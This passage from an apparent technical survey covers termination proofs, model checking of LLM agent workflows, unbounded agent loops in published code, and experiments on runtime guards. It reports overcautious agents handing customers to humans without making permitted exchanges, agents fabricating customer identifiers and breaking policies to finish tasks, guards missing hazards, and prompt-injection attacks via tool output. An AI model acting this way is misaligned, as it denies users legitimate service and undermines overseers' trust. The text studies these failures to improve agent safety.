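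Fairness is a reasonable assumption about a scheduler that gives each process a turn in rotation, because anyone can confirm it by reading the scheduler's code. For the ticket agent, fairness is an assumption about a learned component, since nothing in the agent's code makes the model choose `close`. The self-reinforcing repetition that Pipis and colleagues measured is evidence against this assumption. Even if the assumption is true, it doesn't limit how many turns the model can take before choosing `close`.

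A probabilistic rule could replace the assumption. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a logic called PCTL, which can express "the ticket closes with probability at least 0.99". But checking such a rule requires a probability for every edge, and the chance that a language model closes a ticket depends on history that the five-node graph leaves out.

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, model-check the protocols by which several agents share locks and exchange messages. They deliberately leave out liveness, arguing that a reviewer agent may legitimately reject drafts indefinitely, so requiring guaranteed termination would rule out correct protocols. Their protocols do declare each process weakly fair, but that would only oblige the reviewer to keep taking steps, which it could do by rejecting every draft. Leaving out liveness is sensible for a general tool, but at a support desk the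 service requirement forbids endless rejection.

### Counters that do not refill

With the turn counter, the service requirement holds without any fairness assumption. The counter splits `model`, `approve` and `delete` into 50 states each, one for each number of turns left, which makes 152 states with `take` and `close`. Every return to `model`, after a retry or a deletion, leads to a copy with one fewer turn left, and when no turns remain the agent can only go on to `close`. Every cycle now passes through `close`, so the search finds no violation. Like the earlier proof, this result assumes that every call returns.

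Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, proves termination in the same way for a loop in which a "Writer" model drafts an answer and a "Critic" model comments on it. The loop ends when the Critic approves, successive drafts stop changing in meaning, the measured quality stops rising, or the number of rounds reaches a maximum, T_max. The theorem is that the loop halts within T_max rounds for any sequence of drafts, even an adversarial one. The proof requires only that each round raises the count by exactly one and that no setting can switch off the test against T_max. The variant is T_max minus the count, and the proof does not use the other three stopping conditions.

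An earlier version of the project claimed that each revision brings the drafts closer to a unique final answer. Shrivastava withdrew this claim for lack of proof and instead measured the distance in meaning between successive drafts on 60 test questions. The distance shrank on average, but it shrank at every round in only about 5% of runs, so it cannot serve as a variant. Using it to stop once the drafts had settled still reduced token use by 38% compared with always running six rounds, with no detectable loss of quality.

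Shrivastava calls the theorem machine-checked, which here means that a suite of tests passes, not that a proof assistant has verified the argument. The difference matters in the paper's simplified listing of the stopping function, which returns "continue" when there is no earlier draft to compare, before it checks the round count. With T_max set to one, the function would allow a second round. The theorem still holds because the surrounding loop has the same limit.

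Like the turn counter, the theorem limits the number of rounds, but it limits time only if each call also has a time limit. With three calls per round, 60 seconds per call and no automatic retries, six rounds spend at most 18 minutes on calls. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a general version of this time limit from a scheduler design by Wei. If step v has a time limit τ(v) and may retry b(v) times, the total time is at most the sum of τ(v) × (b(v) + 1) over all steps.

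Wei's bound assumes that a finished step stays finished. Bhardwaj and colleagues drop this assumption and let a failed step reopen an earlier one, as when a failed test reopens the coding step, which they call a repair. A repair restores the attempts that the reopened steps had used, so the number of attempts left is no longer a variant. Giving each step its own limit on repairs does not guarantee termination, because two steps can then reopen each other forever without either reaching its limit.

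Their solution is a single budget of R repairs for the whole graph. The variant becomes a pair, the repairs left and the attempts left, in which the attempts may rise only when the repairs fall. The maximum number of attempts is then R + 1 times the maximum without repairs. For example, four steps with five attempts each and three repairs can take at most (3 + 1) × (4 × 5) = 80 attempts. The ticket agent would need a separate budget for each ticket, shared by all of that ticket's steps, because a budget for the agent's whole lifetime would run out, as a lifetime spending limit does.

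### What Agentproof can check

Writing a graph by hand takes work and can introduce errors. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts the graph from workflows written in the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. The paper estimates that describing an eight-node email workflow for the general-purpose model checker SPIN would take about 60 lines written by hand.

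The tool runs six structural checks, such as whether every reachable node has a path to an exit and whether any node is a dead end. It also accepts seven forms of rule and compiles each into an automaton:

| Rule | Meaning | States in the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| `G !a` | a never happens | 2 |
| `a -> F b` | after a, b happens before a happens again | 3 |
| `a U b` | a holds at every step until b happens | 3 |
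| `a -> F[<=k] b` | after a, b happens within k steps | k + 2 |
| `a -> F b -> F c` | after a, b and then c happen before a happens again | n + 1 for a chain of n |
| `(A) AND (B)` | both rules hold | size of A × size of B |
| `(A) OR (B)` | at least one rule holds | size of A × size of B |

The automaton for the rule `a -> F b` registers a violation only if `a` happens twice without `b` in between, even though the rule looks like a liveness property. The ticket agent's graph passes `take -> F close` because its retry cycle never returns to `take`. The graph also passes the structural check for exits if `close` counts as the exit, because `model` has an edge to `close`. That check establishes that the agent can always close the ticket, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent eventually will.

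The rule with a step limit catches the retry cycle, since a deadline is a safety property and 50 retries in a row violate "take -> F[<=50] close". But the extracted graph contains no variables, so it omits any turn counter in the code. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that the search also follows paths that cannot occur at runtime. Whether or not the code has a counter, the ticket agent fails the rule with a step limit and passes the rule without one. A developer therefore cannot use either rule to check for the counter without writing it into the graph as separate nodes.

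The rule language also handles approval badly, because its rules cannot refer to the past. The sample policy labelled "deploy approval", `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, requires an approval after the deployment. To require a human step beforehand, a developer has to use an optional structural check, which removes all human nodes and tests whether a sensitive tool is still reachable. This is the reachability test from above, so it would miss the batch deletion. The default check is even weaker and tests only whether the graph contains a human node.

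Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes, which they wrote themselves to include typical defects. Five had structural defects: two had dead ends, one had an exit that no path reached, one had a wrongly labelled branch and one had a tool node that declared no tools. The unreachable exit was in a brainstorming workflow whose agents took turns forever. Ten workflows lacked a human step that the policy required, although some of these arguably did not need one. The results show that the tool can find planted defects, but they do not measure how common such defects are.

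The tests do illustrate the advantage of an exhaustive search. Xavier and colleagues also ran each workflow's graph ten times along random paths. In one workflow, all ten runs missed a branch that drafted an email without human review, but the product search found it. The largest product had 24 states, so size was not an obstacle. All 15 test policies fitted the seven forms, but the same team had designed the rule language.

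*AgentVerify* (2026) offers much weaker evidence. It describes the language model as a nondeterministic oracle inside a finite-state machine. That would suit a search of all paths, but the experiment checks recorded runs, each of which covers only one path. The method was 86.67% accurate on 15 synthetic scenarios, compared with 80% for simple conditions checked before and after each action. The difference is one scenario and is not statistically significant (p = 0.43). The paper's own runtime monitor scored 6.67% because it missed violations that took more steps than its time horizon.

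### Properties for multi-agent systems

Allegrini and colleagues approach the problem from the other end, by listing what a multi-agent system should satisfy. They describe a host agent, which splits a user's request into subtasks and delegates them, and a life cycle with 11 states for each subtask. Allegrini and colleagues trimmed the list from 31 properties to 30 in the revised version. In their formulas, A means "on every path", E "on some path", G "always" and F "eventually":

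| Their label | Property | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness | every new subtask eventually ends as completed, error or cancelled | AG(created → AF ended) |
| Safety | a subtask becomes completed only from the state "in progress" | AG(completed → previous state was in progress) |
| Completeness | every request leads to a plan or a clarification | AG(request → AF(plan or clarification)) |
| Fairness | every call to another agent eventually gets a response | AG(call → AF response) |
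| Reachability | the host agent can reach a reply to the user | EF reply |

"AF close" means that every run eventually closes the ticket, while "EF close" means only that some run does. In the ticket agent's graph without a counter, "EF close" is true and "AF close" is false, so the agent can close the ticket but isn't guaranteed to.

The liveness property for subtasks has the same weakness as the ticket agent. A subtask can fail, wait for a retry, be dispatched again, start and fail again, without end. This cycle satisfies the other 13 properties of the life cycle and violates only the requirement that every subtask ends. That requirement therefore depends on a retry policy that eventually stops retrying.

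Allegrini and colleagues list the fairness property among those to verify, but they also describe it as an assumption, without which the host agent could wait forever for an unresponsive partner. They count a timeout as one way a call can end. If the host agent's own scaffold imposes the timeout, the property can be proved from the scaffold's code. Otherwise, whether it holds depends on someone else's server.

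Allegrini and colleagues did not check these properties on a running system. In the section titled "case study", they assign properties to four parts of the architecture and argue which attacks these would stop, but they report no run of a model checker. Their argument also assumes that a module correctly validates every outside agent and tool. They leave deriving the models from code and checking them to future work. The list of properties is useful as a specification, but it is not evidence that any agent meets it.

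### When the running agent leaves the graph

A search of the product covers every path of the graph, so the guarantee applies to the running agent only if it stays on those paths. TraceFix measures how far an agent can stray. Xia and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 design protocols for 48 tasks and sent it counterexamples from the model checker until each protocol passed. Thirty passed at the first attempt and the rest after at most four repairs. The final search took less than a minute for every protocol, and the largest covered 7.7 million states.

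Within the bounds of the search, none of the verified protocols can deadlock. Xia and colleagues then had agents carry out 15 of the tasks in 270 runs, using either a verified protocol or one that had failed the check. Deadlock or livelock (activity without progress) ended 31.1% of runs with the unverified protocols and 14.1% of runs with the verified ones. Runs with verified protocols still failed partly because the search did not test for livelock, and partly because the agents received the order of steps only as a prompt. A monitor restricted which locks and message channels the agents could use, but not the order in which they used them. The runtime experiments used small OpenAI models from 2025, and newer models may follow the order more reliably.

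The formal description can also stop matching the system. When some of the checker's searches ran out of time, the repairs simplified the retries in the protocol but not in the running simulation. The protocol that then passed the check no longer included the retry behaviour that had made it hard to check.

Automatic extraction reduces this risk but does not remove it. For LangGraph, Agentproof identifies a human step by the word "human" in the node's name. It classifies an approval step without that word as a language model, which causes a false alarm. It would also classify a node called `human_review` as a human step even if the node calls a language model, and this error is more dangerous. Agentproof's extractors found every node and edge in tests on 27 small examples, but Xavier and colleagues have not measured how the extractors perform on real projects. If an agent can change its own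 workflow while running, someone also has to repeat the check after each change.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found a similar gap in their own work. Six times, they discovered that their system declared a bound that no code enforced, and a proposition in their paper assumed that one of these bounds held. Proof assistants do not close this gap. *PerMIT* (2026) proves in Lean that a design for agents' long-term memory protects their actions against attacks, for any agent strategy. The paper notes that Lean certifies the formal statements but not that a deployed scaffold matches them.

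The graph can also be wrong about what a tool does. The ticket agent's retry edge includes "a harmless lookup", and the search does not check whether the lookup is harmless. If the lookup tool also merges duplicate customer records, the agent can destroy data without visiting `delete`. A shell tool causes the same problem here as in the earlier proof of the approval requirement.

The graph also does not represent the content of an action. The node `approve` does not record which customer's data the person saw, so the proof holds even if the person approves the wrong deletion. A reply that promises a refund the company does not offer counts as a step toward `close`, just as a correct reply does.

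## Missing stopping bounds in published agent code

The proof that the ticket agent finishes every ticket needs a stopping bound, a limit that ends the loop whatever the model outputs. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched 6,549 published agent projects for loops without a stopping bound and confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects.

They call the fault an infinite agentic loop, meaning a feedback path that repeatedly triggers costly or state-growing actions "without an effective stopping bound". A feedback path is a route through the program that leads back to where it began, for example from a model call to a tool and back to the model. A model call is a costly action, and adding a message to the history is a state-growing one. Despite the word "infinite", the definition requires only that the code allows an endless run.

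### Why an exit is not always a bound

The main example is a loop in a project called Bisheng. The loop calls the model, and if the reply requests a web search, the code adds the reply and the search to the history and calls the model again. The loop ends when a reply requests no tools. Hou and colleagues do not count this exit as a bound, because the model's output determines whether the program takes it. Such a loop may still terminate almost surely, but nothing in the code limits the number of turns. Exits that depend on tool results, errors or the state of a remote system do not limit it either.

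A bound also has to cover the whole feedback path. Suppose an evaluator keeps sending an answer back for revision, and each revision calls an agent limited to ten turns. That limit ends each revision but doesn't restrict the number of revisions. Similarly, the time limits on the ticket agent's tool calls do not bound its inner loop, so without the turn counter, that loop fits the definition.

### How the scan works

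The team's tool, IAL-Scan, analyses Python code without running it:

1. It extracts facts from the code: loops and routing decisions, model and tool calls, updates to lasting state, exits and possible bounds. Agent frameworks often hide loops. In LangGraph, for instance, a developer connects nodes with edges, and the framework runs any resulting cycle without a visible while-loop. The tool therefore includes descriptions of how eight frameworks behave.
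2. It builds a graph from these facts, with an edge wherever execution can pass from one element to another.
3. It finds the graph's strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes where every node can reach every other. Every cycle lies inside such a component. The tool leaves exits and bounds out of this step, since they describe how repetition might stop.
4. It discards components that an agent can never reach or that contain no agent action, costly call or growing state. It also discards familiar harmless loops, such as fetching successive pages of results or keeping a service alive.
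5. For each remaining component, it identifies what controls the repetition and tests whether a bound covers the path. A framework's default limit counts as a bound.
6. A language model, GPT-5.5, reviews what is left. It can remove candidates but cannot add any.

The fourth step matters for open-ended agents. The ticket agent's outer loop is meant to keep a service running, so if a tool required a bound on that loop, the developer would have to break the continuity requirement to comply.

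### What the scan found

The corpus consisted of applications with at least one GitHub star, excluding tutorials and the frameworks themselves. The first five steps produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model cut these to 74 reports. Two of the researchers independently inspected each report, and the team confirmed 68. The other six were real loops whose bounds the tool had missed, such as a counter outside the loop body.

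| Pattern | Confirmed loops | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow cycles without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that trigger the agent again | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

By definition, all 68 cases lack a strong bound. The other root causes overlap. Tool results control retries in 28 cases, the model's output controls termination in 26, and 23 have no exit.

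One of the unlimited retries is in LiteRAG, where a planner asks a model for a plan. In simplified form:

```
accepted = false
while not accepted:
    parsed = false
    while not parsed:
        reply = model(request)
        try:
            plan = parse(reply)
            parsed = true
        except:
            pass                    # discards the error
    accepted = acceptable(plan)
```

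Suppose the model puts a sentence of explanation before the plan, and the parser accepts only the plan. The parser raises an error, the code discards the error, and the inner loop calls the model again. If the request has not changed and the model uses greedy decoding, the same reply will cause the same error. Limiting the inner loop would not be enough, because the planner can also produce well-formed plans that the code rejects, and each rejection restarts the inner loop. A single limit on the total number of model calls would cover both loops.

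An assistant that NVIDIA published has a similar fault. When the model's output is empty, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the history and tries again, with no limit on the number of attempts. The request does change between attempts, but it also grows with every failure.

### What the count leaves open

The 47 projects are about 0.7% of the corpus, which is a lower bound on the share with such loops because nobody knows how many IAL-Scan missed. Hou and colleagues also had the coding agent Codex and a plain language model search the 264 projects with candidates. They flagged 239 more locations, and manual review confirmed that seven were failures IAL-Scan had missed. The other 6,285 projects were not searched a second time in this way.

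The language-model filter may also have removed real failures among the 266 candidates it rejected in the original run. When the team reran it twice on the same 340 candidates, it dropped four of the 68 confirmed loops the first time and eight the second.

In the most common design, an agent's exit depends on the model, and the 0.7% figure is also not the share of agents built this way. Many of these agents have a turn limit, and some may have one only because their framework supplies it.

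The scan finds loops that could keep running, but it does not show that any of them did, or that a real model would keep sending LiteRAG malformed plans. Hou and colleagues assume that an attacker can influence the model through prompts, documents or error conditions, which makes a long run more plausible than it would be by chance alone. At a support desk, any customer could do this by writing a ticket.

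They also exclude agents that follow the code's rules but make no progress. If the ticket agent looks up the same order 50 times and then hands the ticket over, its code has none of the faults that IAL-Scan detects.

### Default turn limits

Frameworks differ in whether they stop a loop when the developer has set no limit. LangGraph stops after 25 steps by default, according to the *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* page of LangChain's reference documentation. If one node calls the model and another runs the tools, 25 steps allow about 12 rounds of tool use. LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* explains that the limit "prevents infinite loops" and that developers can raise it.

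OpenAI's *Running agents* describes how the loop in the company's kit for building agents ends when the model returns a final output and raises an error if it exceeds the turn limit. Tessl's *Core agents*, a third-party copy of the documentation for version 0.6.0, gives the default limit as 10 turns. A later release kept that default but let developers turn the limit off, according to the release notes on NewReleases.

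| Software | Default limit | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 25 steps | raises an error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 10 turns | raises an error |
| Anthropic's agent kit | none on turns or cost | – |
| OpenCode | none on steps or cost | – |

The entry for OpenCode, a coding agent, comes from *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026). The paper's experiments had to rely on a limit of 2,400 seconds per turn instead.

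LangGraph limits the number of steps by default, yet 23 of the 68 confirmed loops are in projects that use it. A step limit covers only repetition that the framework can count. The retry loop in NVIDIA's assistant runs inside a single function, so a framework that treats each call of that function as one step would not count the retries.

A default limit also ends a run before its work is finished. One developer wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, that they could not retrieve the final output or the last tool result after the error. If the ticket agent's inner loop used such a limit, the scaffold would have to catch the error and hand the ticket to a person. Otherwise the ticket would stay open, and the error could also stop the outer loop, which would breach the continuity requirement.

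Turn limits do not control spending, because turns vary in cost. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) ran a retry loop under several frameworks' turn or step limits and compared the cost with a small dollar budget. The most expensive case cost about 14 times the budget.

### Loops that did run on

*Token Budgets* also catalogues 63 confirmed cases in which agents overspent, taken from the issue trackers of 21 projects between 2023 and 2026. In one, Claude Code kept compacting its context (shortening its own history) in a loop, and a user spent 235 dollars in four days. Retry loops are the largest group in the wider catalogue, with 27 of 110 entries, though two raters agreed only moderately on how to group the entries. Khan selected projects partly because they had reported such problems, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur but not how often.

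Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, examined 255 bugs that appear only when the model responds in a particular way. The reports came from Codex, Gemini-CLI, LangChain and CrewAI. Of these bugs, 33 were retry loops and nine were hangs. In one retry loop, Gemini-CLI tried to replace a passage of text that did not exactly match anything in the file. The edit failed, and the agent kept rereading the file and attempting edits with the same mistake until it reached a limit or the user closed the session.

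The proofs about the ticket agent assume that every tool call returns if the scaffold puts a time limit on it. That assumption failed in one of the hangs. When a shell command in Codex reached its time limit, the scaffold killed the command's main process, but a child process survived and kept the output channel open. The scaffold kept waiting for that channel to close, so the agent never reached its next turn, and a turn counter could not have stopped it. The time limit has to end the scaffold's wait even if some of the command's processes are still running.

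### Agents that stop too late or too early

Issue trackers record only what users notice and report, but controlled experiments can measure how often agents fail to stop. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced faults into coding tasks that agents could otherwise solve. Some of these faults, such as a read-only source folder, could be fixed only with outside help. They recorded 19,371 runs with eight models and marked the step at which each agent had enough evidence that it was blocked.

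For faults that needed outside help, this took 7.5 steps on average. The agents then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of the runs used up the 80-step budget. Adding a tool for passing the problem to a person, with instructions for using it, cut this share to 6.7%. The effect varied widely by model. The two GPT-5.6 models never exhausted the budget even without the tool, while one small Qwen model rarely used it. The tool also caused some agents to give up too soon. In ten runs, they handed over an empty patch because of a temporary fault that would have cleared after another attempt.

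These results support giving the ticket agent's model a handover action, but not relying on the model to choose it. Even with that action available, about one in 15 blocked runs ended only because of the step limit.

Agents also continue after they have succeeded. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved a coding agent's changes after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. In their main experiments with two open models, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in successful runs came after the first correct version. The figure was 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Luna. Much of this work was checking, which is reasonable for an agent that cannot see the tests. But in the settings where they tracked later changes, in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent then broke it and ended with a wrong one.

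Stopping too early is the opposite fault, and a stopping bound does nothing to prevent it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) includes both faults in its classification of failures from seven multi-agent frameworks. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) lists the shares as 15.7% for repeated steps, 12.4% for not recognising when to terminate and 6.2% for premature termination. Those failures came from older models, but newer agents still stop early. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-Max had to carry out a research project. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it had proposed a hypothesis, written no code and said it was ready for the next instruction.

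Agents sometimes stop early when they are close to success. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) found that most failures on its long tasks were timeouts, but in 124 runs the agent ended the work itself. In 14 of these, the agent had earned at least three quarters of the available score when it stopped with the task incomplete.

A scaffold can reduce early stopping by requiring evidence before it accepts that a task is complete. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) started agents from points where that evidence was still missing. An ordinary controller stopped without it in 40 of 66 runs, while one that required evidence never did. Across all the runs, including those that started with the evidence in place, the stricter controller reached a completion supported by evidence in 97 of 132, compared with 92 for the ordinary one. The ticket agent's scaffold has no such check, so a model that closes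 every ticket on its first turn would satisfy the service requirement without answering anyone.

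## Experiments on blocking unsafe actions and finishing tasks

When the ticket agent's scaffold blocks an unapproved deletion, the approval requirement holds, but the customer still has no answer. A monitor that can only halt an agent enforces only safety properties, so finishing the ticket after a refusal depends on the model. Several research teams have measured both safety and task completion in the same runs, which gives some idea of how much blocking reduces completion.

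The most useful measure is the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly with no rule broken on the way. For each run, let success be 1 if the task ends in the right state and 0 otherwise, and let violation be 1 if the agent broke at least one rule:

```
success rate         =  average of  success
safe success rate    =  average of  success × (1 − violation)
unsafe success rate  =  success rate − safe success rate
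```

An agent has a safe success rate of zero if it completes every task by forbidden means, or if it never acts and every task requires action.

### The Verifier Tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The agent has a written policy and tools that read and change a database, and it succeeds if the database ends in the expected state. They ran 50 airline and 115 retail tasks three times each with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three designs:

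- Tool-Calling executes whatever the model proposes.
- Triad has the same model plan, act and then check the proposed action in separate calls. The checking role is called the verifier, and here it applies only general rules of thumb.
- Triad-Safety also puts the airline's or shop's rules into the verifier's prompt.

A rejected proposal goes back to the model with a reason. If the verifier rejects three proposals in one turn, the scaffold accepts the last one anyway, so the blocking is weaker than the ticket agent's strict blocking. Runs lasted at most 15 turns for GPT-OSS-20B and 30 for GLM-4-9B.

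The verifier stopped up to 94.1% of non-compliant proposals, yet the safe success rate stayed below 5% in all but one setting. Each cell gives the success rate and then the safe success rate:

| Model and tasks | Tool-Calling | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
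| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier. GPT-OSS-20B completed 34 of its 150 unguarded airline runs and broke a rule in all 34. Compared with Tool-Calling, Triad-Safety raised safe success by 0 to 4 percentage points and changed overall success by between −3.4 and +0.6 points. The largest fall is within the variation between runs. Enforcement therefore did little to help these agents finish tasks safely, but it didn't much reduce the number of tasks they finished either. The clearest drawback was computation, since the two designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as Tool-Calling. Part of that increase came from the planner, which Tool-Calling also lacks.

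The verifier stopped 94.1% of bad proposals in retail, yet 20.9% of runs, about 72 of 345, still ended in unsafe success. The forced acceptance after three rejections explains few of these, because only 28 runs in the whole study reached that point. A likelier explanation is that the verifier and the later audit applied different rules. The audit counted made-up identifiers as violations and found them in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In one unguarded run, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted it. The verifier would have let this lookup through, because its prompt required it to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity.

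### What happened after a block

Sah and colleagues attribute the low rate of safe success to poor recovery. They report that after nearly 85% of interventions, the agent finds no safe alternative and loops or stalls until its turns run out, so the forbidden action is blocked but the task is left unfinished. They report a recovery rate of 21% for GPT-OSS-20B in the airline tasks and near zero in retail.

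The paper's own counts support only part of this. A run counts as a "recovery" if it succeeded after at least one intervention, even if it broke a rule elsewhere. Runs with no rejection and no tool error succeeded 21.3% of the time, and runs with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time. A recovery rate of 21% is therefore about the same as these models' success rate without intervention. The near-zero figure for GPT-OSS-20B in retail is based on three safety rejections, and a second measure, which the paper calls policy recovery, is 17.4% in the same setting.

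Consecutive rejections were also rare. Of 2,414 unbroken series of rejections, over 95% contained only one. Usually the model's next proposal satisfied the verifier, and most runs then failed for another reason. But in the 28 runs that reached three rejections, the verifier gave the same reason each time, and only one of these runs succeeded. More turns would probably not have helped. In a separate test on retail tasks, increasing the limit from 15 to 30 turns raised the success rate from 3.2% to 5.2%, and increasing it to 80 brought no further gain.

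In one airline run, the agent recovered after the verifier blocked a refund. The customer wanted a full refund and claimed to have booked ten hours earlier, but the record showed an older booking. After the block, the agent explained the policy, held to it when the customer insisted, and passed the case to a person. The benchmark counted this as success.

### A guard that missed most hazards

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on desktop tasks that the agent could already complete, but with hazards added and the instructions unchanged. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, but the browser's history now also contains entries from other sites, which have to stay. A second model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, judged each action before it took effect. After a block, the agent could try twice more before the run ended as a failure.

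| Outcome of the 45 tasks | No guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Unsafe completion | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| Halted after retries | – | 2 (4.4%) |

The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one, halted another unsafe run and halted one run that had been safe without it. Three changed outcomes are too few to estimate how much blocking hinders task completion. They do show that the guard mostly failed to recognise the hazards. It had classified 79.9% of 324 test actions correctly, but only 50.0% of those taken from the tasks with added hazards. OSGuard is therefore mainly evidence about detecting unsafe actions, which is easy for the ticket agent because it has a log of approvals.

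### When blocking raises completion

Checks of this kind have increased the number of completed tasks. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The cancellation tool in these tasks carries out any well-formed request, even when the policy forbids the cancellation. A forbidden cancellation makes the database wrong, so the task fails, but no error message appears. Such silent failures made up 78% of all failures with GPT-4o mini.

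Reddy and colleagues added four checks in ordinary code that read the database before each change and reject forbidden changes, giving a reason. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. On the 26 tasks where a check fired at least once, the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five trials rose from 8.0% to 26.0%, which matters for an agent that repeatedly handles the same kind of ticket. With GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

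Blocking helped here because the forbidden action would have made the task fail. *PolicyGuard* (2026) classifies 24 of the 50 airline tasks as requiring the agent to refuse. In those tasks, preventing the forbidden change is a large part of succeeding. In the retail tasks, the tools already block many forbidden changes, and extra checks did not improve the results (62.5% before, 57.8% after, on eight tasks).

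A faulty check can block legitimate work. One of the four checks, on baggage, blocked the agent 42 times across the team's runs, and 40 of those blocks stopped a change that the correct solution makes. Language-model judges have the same problem to varying degrees. Ray reran tasks with such a judge deciding which actions to allow. The success rate was 25.4% without a judge, 24.3% with a 7-billion-parameter judge and 18.0% with a 3-billion-parameter one.

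The checks also did not eliminate the retry loop. In task 39, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five trials.

Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that part of their gain may come from the reason given with each rejection. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, offer a way to separate the two effects. Their system has a language model write a policy as a Python function, and a program verifier proves that the function meets its formal constraints. At runtime, the function judges each action. They tested it on agents under attack, for example from instructions hidden in a tool's output, and compared five responses to a detected violation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the averages over four kinds of attack were:

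| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Explain it and block the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

With no defence, 51.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 42.1% of tasks. It completed 61.7% when there was no attack. The last response in the table stopped the attacks with no visible loss of completed tasks, while ending the task lost all the work. All five responses used the same kind of policy check, so the results differed because of what the agent could do next.

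Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest agent in the test, completed 89.0% of tasks undefended and 85.1% with VeriGuard, although the other three models improved. The violations in this test are also unusually easy to skip, because an attacker has added them to a legitimate task and the agent can still finish without the blocked step. An agent can't finish this way when the customer's own request is forbidden. The proof also leaves one step unverified, in which a language model extracts the function's inputs from the agent's text.

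Two other benchmarks suggest that an explanation helps, though both concern faulty tools. In *AgentFaultBench* (2026), adding recovery guidance to a safety-only design raised safe success by 16.2 points for GPT-4o mini, 2.3 for GPT-4.1 mini and 4.3 for GPT-4.1. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), giving agents advice after a tool had silently failed raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1%. The agents then retried the call in 14.0% of cases and switched to a suggested substitute in 48.6%.

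### Planning within the rules

*Soteria* checks the agent's plan before execution and also guides the agent to the end of the task. The plan is a graph of steps with conditions on the branches, and the check also looks for points where the agent could get stuck. If the check fails, the agent repairs the plan, up to eight times. During execution, a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule, and the agent sees which steps remain.

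The test covered 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, which involve long work with files and documents. It used four models and compared Soteria with no guardrail and with three systems that check actions at runtime. One of these, AgentSpec, applies formal rules to each action. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, again with success first and safe success second:

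| Tasks | No guardrail | AgentSpec | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% / 52.0% | 62.0% / 56.0% | 88.0% / 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% / 46.5% | 44.7% / 37.7% | 90.4% / 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% / 11.6% | 27.9% / 9.3% | 18.6% / 18.6% |

The retail row is the best evidence that runtime checks alone can reduce task completion with a strong model. All three systems lowered the success rate to between 35.1% and 44.7%, and safe success fell too. But each task had only one attempt, so some of the difference may be chance.

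Most of Soteria's gain in retail cannot come from preventing violations, since the unguarded agent completed only 53.5% of tasks even when violations are ignored. The agent was too cautious: it made the expected database change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and it transferred the customer to a human in 23 tasks. In one of those 23, it used 11 tool calls to identify the customer, the order and the product, then transferred the customer without making the exchange. When given a plan that specified the change, it made the exchange. The ticket agent's service requirement would not detect this kind of failure, because a transfer to a human satisfies it.

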